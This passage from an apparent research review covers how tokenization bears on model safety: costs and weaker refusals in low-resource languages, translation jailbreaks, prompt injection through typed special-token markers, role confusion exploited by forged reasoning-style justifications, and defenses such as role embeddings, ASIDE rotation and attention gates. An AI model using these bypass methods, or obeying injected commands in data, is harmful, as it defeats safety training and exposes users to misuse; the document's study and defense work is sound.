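- Steger and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), found that it made GPT-2 XL more robust, even to cuts chosen to cause errors.
- The amount matters. In *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), Chai and colleagues found that moderate dropout after pre-training helped, while high rates conflicted with what the model had already learned.
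- Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on varied cuts of English questions. Accuracy across languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random cuts, but it also rose on canonical text, from 78.3% to 81.8%. The relative loss stayed at about 8.6%, so the model got better at the task without becoming less sensitive to the cuts.

Splitting text into tokens at random from the start of training is less well studied. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) tested it in encoder models, which analyze text instead of writing it, and found larger benefits when training data was scarce.

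### How far this speaks to refusals

TokSuite's models had no post-training, so they never learned to refuse anything. No published study seems to compare refusal rates between models that differ only in their tokenizer. TokSuite's fourteen models are public, so someone could run this comparison by giving them all the same post-training. The models are small, though, so the results might not hold for large ones.

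Robustness tests measure whether a model still understands altered text. A model that no longer understands a harmful request may fail to refuse it, but it probably can't give a useful answer either. A model that still understands the request but no longer refuses it is more dangerous. Ghosh and Jyothi cite evidence from English that safety training may not carry over to unusual segmentations. A high robustness score therefore doesn't show that a model will still refuse harmful requests.

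The results may matter more directly for safety classifiers, which are often much smaller than the models they protect. In TokSuite, the 300-million-parameter model lost 20% of its accuracy when English text contained errors such as typos and look-alike characters, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 9%. A small classifier could therefore misclassify an altered request that the larger model it protects can still process correctly. Nobody has tested this with TokSuite, but a laboratory could check its own classifier by running the usual harmful requests with typing errors and styled characters added.

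### Byte-level models

A model that reads single bytes can split a text in only one way, and its vocabulary contains no leftover fragments or usernames. *Bolmo* (2025), which describes a family of byte-level models, rejects the term "tokenizer-free" that is sometimes used for such models. UTF-8, the standard that turns characters into bytes, still acts as a tokenizer with 256 entries. As Alqahtani and colleagues put it, byte-level models relocate tokenizer design more than they eliminate it.

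Bolmo learns to group bytes into larger patches before most of its layers process them, which may bring back some of the weaknesses of subword tokenizers. Bolmo-1B lost 23% of its accuracy on English text with typos and similar errors, more than any of the fourteen TokSuite models, while the plain byte model with ByT5's tokenizer lost 14%. Bolmo was also trained differently, so the patches may not be the cause. Using bytes doesn't protect against Unicode styling either, and the ByT5 model lost 53% of its accuracy on styled text.

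Refusals are as poorly studied here as in the other comparisons. There seems to be no published test of how reliably a byte-level model declines harmful requests. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte-level models still trail others in training efficiency and performance, so developers have had little reason to build large ones. Byte-level models also need far more tokens to represent the same text. Across TokSuite's five languages, ByT5 uses an average of 5.8 tokens per word, compared with 1.5 for mBERT, the fewest of any tokenizer in the set. ByT5 averages 4.4 tokens per word in English and 7.7 in Farsi.

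## Languages: token costs and weaker refusals

With many ordinary tokenizers, the number of tokens needed for the same text varies far more between languages than it does with ByT5. Speakers of some languages therefore pay more for the same text. Models also tend to refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little text online, which are often the languages whose text tokenizers split into the most pieces. The evidence that tokenizers cause the higher costs is much stronger than the evidence that they cause the weaker refusals.

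### How many more tokens the same text takes

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compares how many tokens the same 2,000 or so sentences need in English and in human translations across 200 languages. With the tokenizer GPT-4 used at the time, Portuguese came closest to English, needing 1.48 times as many tokens. Bulgarian needed 2.64 times as many, Burmese 11.7 and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15.05. One Shan word for "you" takes nine tokens because it consists of a consonant and three marks that the tokenizer encodes separately. Reading text as bytes narrows the gap, but ByT5, which does this, still needs 3.94 times as many tokens for Shan as for English.

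*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined the cost and quality of OpenAI's service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got poorer results.

Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages, and four rows show the range:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (o200k) | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
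|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

(Tokens per word, divided by tokens per word in English.)

These ratios compare words rather than whole texts. One Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so 7.36 probably overstates how many extra tokens an Amharic translation needs.

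A larger vocabulary helps only if it has entries for the language. The vocabularies of GPT-5 and Llama 4 both have about 200,000 entries, but GPT-5's ratio of Amharic to English tokens is more than twice Llama 4's. The script also matters. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Bambara takes 1.98 times as many tokens as English when written in Latin letters and 8.92 times as many when written in N'Ko. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes the same split among languages with few speakers, where those in Latin script need relatively few tokens and the others need far more.

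Some large gaps remain outside Africa too. With the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3, Hindi takes 4.46 times as many tokens as English, Gujarati 6.80, Burmese 9.02 and Odia 9.79, according to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026). (A ratio can also fall because English becomes more expensive, as it did when Anthropic changed Claude's tokenizer.)

### What five times the tokens means in practice

A ratio of five lies between Hindi and Gujarati in Qwen3. To see what it does to a user, take the price and context window of Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and 1 million tokens, and assume that the model writes 50 tokens per second:

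| | English | A language with five times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a long document | 100,000 tokens, $0.80 | 500,000 tokens, $4.00 |
| Writing a short answer | 400 tokens, 8 seconds | 2,000 tokens, 40 seconds |
| Such documents that fit in the window | 10 | 2 |

In a language that needs five times as many tokens as English for the same content, a million-token window holds only as much as 200,000 tokens of English. The model also has to read five times as many tokens before it starts to answer. In a long session, the software has to drop or summarize older messages after a fifth as much conversation.

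### Refusals in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) report the most detailed recent measurement of refusals. They gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of the archive, and a low-resource language makes up less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages tested were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

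| Requests refused | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 10 high-resource languages | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Harmful, 7 medium-resource languages | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| Harmful, 6 low-resource languages | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |
| Harmless, 6 low-resource languages | 13.5% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 9.8% |

The averages hide some extreme cases, in which Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of the harmful requests but also 39.8% of the harmless ones, so the higher refusal rate doesn't show that it was much better at telling them apart.

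GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 600. Most of its errors were answers that it counted as refusals and the humans didn't, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower than the measured ones. An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to someone who wants to do harm, for example because it is nonsense, and the judge didn't check for this.

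### Larger and newer models

The gap also appears in larger models. In a 2023 experiment, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) include the experiment in their review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*.

The evidence for newer commercial models is thinner. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. But the study used only 14 requests per language. The English requests were blunt, while the others had a historical or cultural framing, so the gap may not be due to language alone. The program that counted refusals searched for English phrases such as "I can't", so it would have missed many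 refusals written in Yoruba.

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. A model's answers got the same safety label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. This figure makes the models look more inconsistent than they are, because a single deviating language breaks the agreement. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time (0.84<sup>12</sup>). Some of the disagreement must also come from the judge, GPT-4o, which matched human labels only moderately well.

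Neither study includes models as recent as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, in which the gap may be smaller. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared over 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation into low-resource languages has improved with successive releases, though better translation doesn't guarantee better refusals.

### Does fragmentation weaken refusals?

There are three main explanations for the gap. Splitting words into many pieces may distort a request before the model's safety training can have any effect. The model may detect that the request is harmful but still not refuse it. Or developers may have given the model too little safety training in the language.

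Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, provide some support for fragmentation. They looked at the internal states of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average state for harmful English prompts minus the average for safe ones gives a "refusal direction" *r*<sub>en</sub>, and the same subtraction in another language gives *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is

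(*r*<sub>ℓ</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>)

If *r*<sub>en</sub> is (4, 0) and *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> is (0.4, 3), the share is 1.6/16, or 10%. Harm changes the state in the other language, but mostly in a different direction. For directly translated prompts, the measured shares were:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
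| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Oppong and colleagues think severe fragmentation, particularly in Amharic, probably distorts these measurements. They treat it as a possible confounder and did not test it separately.

The results in the table don't fit well with fragmentation as the main cause. Of these four languages, GPT-5's tokenizer splits Amharic by far the most (7.36 times as much as English, against 1.35 to 1.57 times for the others), and GPT-4's tokenizer also splits it much more than Hausa. But in Mistral, Amharic retains more of the signal than Hausa or Swahili does. Swahili's share is the highest in the table for one model and, within rounding, the lowest for another.

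Misspellings provide more direct evidence that unusual splits can weaken refusals. Changing a word's spelling but keeping its sound can make the tokenizer split it into unfamiliar pieces. Models often still understand a harmful request written this way but refuse it less reliably, which suggests that refusals depend partly on familiar tokens. However, a misspelled English word differs from an Amharic word because the Amharic word's pieces have at least appeared in that order in the training data.

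Combining two of the studies gives another rough check. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 use essentially the same tokenizer, so the token ratios in *Defragmenting Language Models* can be set beside the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured:

| Language | Tokens relative to English | Harmful requests Qwen2.5 7B refused |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | 2.62 | 67.0% |
| Amharic | 4.12 | 4.4% |
| Hindi | 4.46 | 66.3% |
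| Burmese | 9.02 | 29.5% |

The model refused fifteen times as many harmful requests in Hindi as in Amharic, even though Hindi takes slightly more tokens. Burmese takes twice as many tokens as Amharic and also has a much higher refusal rate. Splitting text into more tokens may lower refusals within a language, but it can't explain differences like these between languages.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also checked for unknown tokens, meaning text that the tokenizer couldn't represent at all, and found none. They ran this check with the tokenizers of two other models, and it doesn't measure the effect of splitting a word into many known pieces.

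### Registering harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models fail to notice harm in low-resource languages or notice it and answer anyway. They took the internal state *h*(*x*) at the last token of each request *x* and averaged it separately over harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the harmfulness direction *v*. Every request then gets a harmfulness score:

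*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

They built *v* from only the ten high-resource languages, then computed scores in the others. They used the AUC to measure how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A made-up example shows how a model can separate the requests perfectly and still fail to refuse. Suppose it refuses whenever the score is above 6:

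| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Low-resource language | 4, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But the scores in the low-resource language are lower overall, so two of the three harmful requests fall below the threshold.

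The real models showed much the same pattern. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest cases, including some where the model rarely refused. Harmful requests in low-resource languages also had lower average scores. Interventions confirmed that the direction affects behavior. Removing it from the internal state cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it made the models refuse more in low-resource languages, although it had to be added more strongly than in English and the models still complied with some harmful requests.

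In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) also found that harm remains detectable inside three models in most of 18 languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu their detectors came close to chance in the later layers. In the languages with the least data, the models may therefore not represent harm clearly enough to trigger a refusal.

The results of Oppong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this. A negative share in their table means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones along the English direction, which is hardly compatible with a high AUC along the same direction. The two groups used different prompts and mostly different layers. Aziz and colleagues also averaged over ten languages, while Oppong and colleagues used only English, and a direction built from several languages may transfer better. It will remain unclear how far the harmfulness signal carries over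 until someone runs both measurements on the same prompts.

Even if Aziz and colleagues are right, the tokenizer could still contribute. Their evidence shows that fragmentation usually doesn't erase the signal, but fragmentation might be one reason the scores are lower. A weak link between harmfulness and refusal inside the model would itself have a cause, and fragmentation and missing training data are both possible causes.

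### Too little safety training

Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of data, both ordinary text and examples of which answers native speakers prefer. The drop from high- to low-resource languages fits this explanation, as does the contrast between Hindi and Amharic. Hindi makes up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl and Amharic makes up less, although the tokenizer splits the two languages to about the same degree.

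A shortage of text in a language usually leaves it with few vocabulary entries, gives the model less to learn from and makes safety examples scarce. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. A model that refuses less in Khmer may therefore lack safety training in Khmer, or it may just understand Khmer poorly.

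### The Somali test

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, measured refusals and fragmentation in the same models. Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and verified translations of the same requests in Somali:

| Model | Tokens per Somali word | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
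| Gemma-2-9B | 2.20 | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Aya-23-8B | 2.34 | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.49 | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% |

In Somali, the rank correlation between low fertility and frequent refusals across the four models is only 0.2. Gemma has the lowest fertility and the highest refusal rate, as we would expect if fragmentation weakened refusals, but Aya has the second-lowest fertility and the lowest refusal rate, and Qwen has the highest fertility and the second-highest refusal rate. Even a perfect correlation would have been weak evidence, because there are only four models and their fertility differs by at most 14%.

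The last column is more informative. Most of the Somali answers from Aya, Llama and Qwen were incoherent, off-topic or in another language. Aya complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali (4%) than in English (17%). Dahir also asked 50 harmless questions in Somali. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of them, and every other model to 2% or less. So Aya, Llama and Qwen mostly fail at Somali in general, and their low refusal rates greatly overstate how much harmful help they would give. Gemma is more worrying because nine of its ten harmful answers were in coherent Somali.

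A refusal rate of 4.4% in Amharic doesn't mean that the model gave useful help with the other 95.6% of requests. Researchers who measure the gap in refusal rates between languages should count unusable answers separately and test harmless requests in the same language.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, a laboratory could train four models on the same text. Two would use a tokenizer that splits Amharic into many pieces, and two would use one that splits it into few. In each pair, one model would get safety training only in English and the other in both English and Amharic.

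If fragmentation weakens refusals, the models whose tokenizer splits Amharic into fewer pieces should refuse more harmful Amharic requests, even without Amharic safety training. If the problem is missing safety data, Amharic safety training should help about equally with either tokenizer. The laboratory could then compare harmfulness scores from all four models to see whether a change made the signal stronger or made the model more likely to act on it. It would also have to check how well each model answers ordinary Amharic questions, since a better tokenizer might improve refusals only by improving the model's Amharic.

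Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Oppong and colleagues wanted to compare their results with a language that has a moderate amount of text and its own safety training, but they say that no open model of the size they studied offers an African language that meets both conditions.

Researchers could run a cheaper test on a finished model by splitting English requests as finely as the tokenizer splits Amharic and measuring how much the refusal rate falls. The wording, language and safety training would stay the same. The test would probably overestimate the effect of fragmentation, because the model never trained on English split that way, so a small drop would be strong evidence that fragmentation is not a major cause. Fragmentation probably contributes something and missing data probably matters more, but no study has measured how much either contributes.

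### Fairer vocabularies and more safety data

Fairer vocabularies reduce the number of tokens that some languages need. Petrov and colleagues report that MuRIL, a model Google trained for Indian languages, uses 1.01 to 1.75 times as many tokens for those languages as for English. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which reallocating vocabulary entries cut tokens per word by 15 to 30% for underserved languages.

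Fully equal token counts across languages are probably out of reach, though. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. Token counts for the same content still varied widely between languages, even when the vocabulary size and the amount and content of the training text were the same. Giving a language a larger share of the vocabulary can also backfire when the model has too little text to learn the new entries, as Meister and colleagues suspect happened with Tamil. None of these studies measured refusals, so a laboratory that changes its vocabulary to even out token counts can count on lower costs but not on better safety.

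Adding safety data has worked better, at least for separate classifiers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a classifier for nine Southeast Asian languages, which its developers trained using a 266,000-prompt dataset. It improved the rate of successful defense by 48% over Meta's LlamaGuard. Quality seems to matter more than volume. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. When one group trained models to imitate refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini without first removing ambiguous ones, successful jailbreaks rose by up to 16.6 percentage points.

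### Recalibration with 32 examples per class

Aziz and colleagues tried to repair refusals without retraining the model. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal states, using requests in the ten high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's internal state when the classifier labels a request harmful and removes it when the label is harmless.

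Across the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, which closes slightly more than half of the gap to high-resource languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The difference between the two rates shows how selectively each model refuses:

| Model | Unchanged | High-resource examples only | With 32 examples per class in the target language |
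|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

(Percentage points, averaged over the six languages.)

The method helped Llama only when the data included target-language examples, and made it worse otherwise. The other two models got most of the benefit from examples in high-resource languages alone. With the same data, an earlier method called CAST averaged 33.6 points, about the same as the unchanged models. The newer method slowed the models by about 2% at most and didn't reduce their scores on a multilingual knowledge test.

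This is much less work for a developer than replacing a tokenizer, but it requires access to the model's internal states, which customers of a closed model don't have. It works unevenly. In Amharic, the classifier recognized 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but Qwen refused only 32.2%. For 52.1% of the requests, the method added the harmfulness direction and Qwen answered anyway.

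## One stream of tokens for instructions and data

A chat model receives the system's rules, the user's messages, the results of tools and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each part begins and ends. The model has to identify who wrote each piece of text, because a message from the user should count as an instruction, while a command buried in a web page should not.

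Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page about tomatoes, and the assistant has just fetched the page. In a simplified format, with the special tokens in italics, the model receives this:

> *start* system *text* Never send private files to anyone. *end* *start* user *text* Summarize the page about tomatoes. *end* *start* reasoning *text* The user wants a summary, so I need the page first. *end* *start* tool *text* Tomatoes need six to eight hours of sun a day. *end* *start* assistant *text*

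The model continues from the last marker, and its next tokens become the answer. If the page also contained an instruction to send a private file, its words would have the same embedding vectors as if the user had typed them, and only the markers would differ.

Chat formats vary between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows the same conversation in two formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct marks the start and end of each user message, while Zephyr-7B has one marker for the user and another for the assistant.

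When markers separate instructions from data in a single stream of tokens, the separation can fail because the tokenizer turns outside text into a real marker, or because the model gives the markers too little weight. The tokenizer fault is much easier to fix.

### When typed text turns into a marker

Each marker is written as a short string of letters and punctuation that anyone can type. In a 2024 post titled *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Karpathy warned that tokenizers often convert this string into the real special token. He compared the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. With such a tokenizer, text on a web page could look to the model like the end of the tool result and the start of a message from the user.

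Willison illustrated the problem with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. By default, Hugging Face's library converted the 13-character string that opens the assistant's turn into one reserved token, number 32001. With the option "split_special_tokens", it converted the string into six ordinary tokens instead, so the model receives the same characters without the reserved token that marks the start of the turn.

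Hugging Face added the option in August 2023, but developers had to turn it on themselves. Willison thought the library's chat-template function would be a better solution, though he wanted confirmation that it correctly handled markers typed by users. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives some reason to doubt this, because it says a template converts the whole conversation into a single string for the tokenizer. The template's markers and the user's look identical in that string, so unless the software has tracked which is which, the tokenizer must treat all of them as real markers or none of them.

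A safer procedure is to tokenize each message separately as ordinary text and then insert the markers' reserved numbers between the messages. This works only if the markers have reserved numbers. Mistral AI says the markers in one of its earlier formats were ordinary text, about three tokens each, and users could insert more of them.

Defaults still differ between libraries. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running open models locally, list protection against this kind of injection as a key feature of their new template engine, which marks the parts of the string that came from outside. With other software, a developer can quickly test whether a typed marker becomes a reserved number by tokenizing a message that contains one. This test is useful even where nobody expects an attack on the model, because typed markers can also disrupt the software around it. In *Token Injection Crashing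 LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, Ding (2025) used them to crash vLLM, a program for serving models to many users.

### How a model tells roles apart

Correct tokenization doesn't fully prevent prompt injection, in which outside text gains authority it shouldn't have. Commercial providers already break up typed markers, but their models are still vulnerable. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace this vulnerability to how models represent roles internally.

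They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, putting one copy inside each type of marker (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). They then recorded the model's internal state at every token of the passage, excluding the markers, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that state which markers surrounded the token.

The classifier works much like the output matrix, but with one row of weights for each role instead of each token. A softmax turns its scores into probabilities. If "user" and "tool" were the only roles and "user" scored 2 points higher, its probability would be 88%. Because all five copies contain the same words, the classifier can only learn how the markers change the internal state, not what user messages or reasoning usually sound like.

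Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. With the correct markers, the classifier assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. Without any markers, the average was 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside the markers of a single user message, the average was again 85%, and the probability that the reasoning came from a user was only 2%. So writing in the style of reasoning changes the model's internal state in the same direction as the reasoning markers do, and more strongly.

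They found the same pattern in four models when they took user messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool markers:

| Model | "User" probability, correct markers | "User" probability, tool markers | "Tool" probability, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

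The markers do have some effect, since the "tool" probability was at most 5% with the correct markers. The models may also represent the true markers in some other direction, which this classifier doesn't measure. But any such information helps only if it affects the models' behavior, and the attacks described below suggest that it often doesn't.

One of the cues comes from the tokenizer. In gpt-oss's format, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so a first word such as "The" has no space before it. As with " at" in GPT-2, the version with a space is a separate vocabulary entry. Of the two, only the entry without the space was enough to strongly raise the "reasoning" probability.

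Position matters more than style in whether a model treats text as system text. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the very start of the input got a "system" probability close to 100%, while a correctly marked system prompt that began at token 100 got about 5%. This may help explain why models sometimes let a user override the system's rules. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the balance of "system" and "user" probabilities predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone.

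### Misread roles and successful attacks

To test whether this confusion affects behavior, Ye and colleagues took 313 harmful requests and had another model write a fabricated justification for answering each one, in the style of the target model's own reasoning. They placed the justification in the user's message, where it should have had no special authority. Without the justifications, the six OpenAI models they tested answered at most 4% of such requests. With them, the three GPT-5 models answered between 17% and 52%, and the other three answered more than 80%.

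They then had each justification rewritten in plainer language while keeping the argument the same, which cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability that the inserted text was reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. A loss of persuasiveness is unlikely to explain the drop, because absurd justifications had worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). Changing only a two-word phrase typical of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning reduced the success rate from 61% to 42%.

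The group also studied the more common kind of prompt injection, in which a command is hidden in a web page that an agent must summarize. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate was 2% where the "user" probability was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The relation held after they controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed. In their regression, raising the "user" probability from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by about six.

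This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection, but all the internal measurements come from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In their write-up, Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount text that sounds like reasoning, including their own, instead of learning to identify where it came from. If so, a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it does next. They also cite a test from May 2026 in which automated prompt injections still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

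### Putting the role into every embedding

A marker appears once, at the start of a message that may be thousands of tokens long. Some researchers have therefore built the role into the vector of every token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports some form of separation by proving that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented if instructions and data share one embedding space and nothing enforces a boundary. A model without a boundary could still have a low failure rate.

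The simpler design comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*. They give each of four roles (system, user, data and output) a learned vector and add it to the embedding of every token with that role:

input vector = *E*<sub>token</sub>[*x*] + *E*<sub>role</sub>[*r*]

Here *x* is the token's number and *r* is its role. For a model as wide as gpt-oss, four role vectors would add only 4 × 2,880 = 11,520 numbers, compared with 579 million in the embedding matrix.

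Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B with this design and tested it on data containing commands to write a particular word. Trained on ordinary examples, the model resisted 66% of these attacks, compared with 51% when it had only special markers. When the training data included examples of attacks, the model resisted 99% of familiar attacks with markers alone, and adding role vectors raised its resistance to less familiar ones from 83% to 90%. Wu and colleagues tested only models with 8 and 13 billion parameters on single exchanges, and found limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defense.

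Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees, so that

(*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*)

If a token's vector is (0.3, 0.4) in an instruction, it is (−0.4, 0.3) in a web page. The second vector is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so it has the same length. The rotation preserves the angles and distances between data tokens, so words with similar vectors remain similar. It adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotated vectors mean.

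Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in three versions, using the same ordinary examples and no attacks. Averaged over the six models, these are the shares of hidden commands that succeeded:

| Test | Markers only | Added role vectors | Rotation (ASIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in text (BIPIA) | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Commands in code-related data (BIPIA) | 15% | 15% | 9% |
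| StruQ, familiar types of attack | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ, other types of attack | 45% | 51% | 36% |

In this retest, added role vectors did little better than markers alone, and on one test they did worse. A likely reason is that the later layers lose the distinction between instructions and data. With either added vectors or rotation, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two in the first layer. With added vectors, its accuracy fell in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model, while with rotation it stayed higher.

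The effect of rotation varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the last test, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while the other four models barely changed. Still, one experiment gives direct evidence that the rotation itself helps. When Zverev and colleagues gave only the hidden commands unrotated vectors, the model followed them almost twice as often.

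### Larger models and attention gates

Rotation did badly in an outside test on a larger model. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, using the best of several adaptations of the method, and found that the model could no longer use tools properly. The model completed 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a test of agents, and almost none on three similar tests.

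The rotation may not be the only cause. To use ASIDE, Shilov and colleagues had to retrain all 21 billion parameters on single exchanges that don't resemble an agent's work. They suspect that such broad retraining on narrow data also explains why the model got worse at questions preceded by worked examples. Their own method, which competes with ASIDE, changes far less of the model.

It works on attention, the part of each layer that determines how much a token draws on each earlier one. A layer has many attention "heads", each with its own pattern. Normally, a head gives token *j* a score *s<sub>j</sub>* and converts the scores into shares with a softmax. The new method multiplies each term by a gate *γ<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1:

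share of token *j* = *γ<sub>j</sub>* exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> *γ<sub>k</sub>* exp(*s<sub>k</sub>*)

Without gates, a trusted and an untrusted token with equal scores each get half of the attention. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the trusted token gets 91% and the untrusted token gets 9%. Every head learns its own gates, so heads that help the model follow instructions can give a web page little attention while other heads still attend to it. Adding gates to Llama 3.3 70B requires only 46,080 numbers.

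The group compared these gates with SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to prefer answers that ignore commands in data. For the attacks, they trained another model to rewrite hidden commands until they worked:

| Defense | gpt-oss-20b: highest attack success | gpt-oss-20b: knowledge test | Llama 3.3 70B: highest attack success | Llama 3.3 70B: knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 97% | 68% | 99% | 56% |
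| SecAlign | 85% | 59% | 82% | 16% |
| Attention gates | 10% | 67% | 1% | 55% |

(The knowledge test is MMLU-Pro, with five worked examples before each question.)

An attack with access to the weights of gpt-oss-20b still reached a 50% success rate against the gates, but it needed about three times as much computation as without them. The gates also made the models worse in some ways. On one of four agent tests, the share of tasks that Llama completed fell from 34% to 18%. And gpt-oss-20b warned users about only 3% of hidden commands in emails, down from 11%.

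### Is training on priorities enough?

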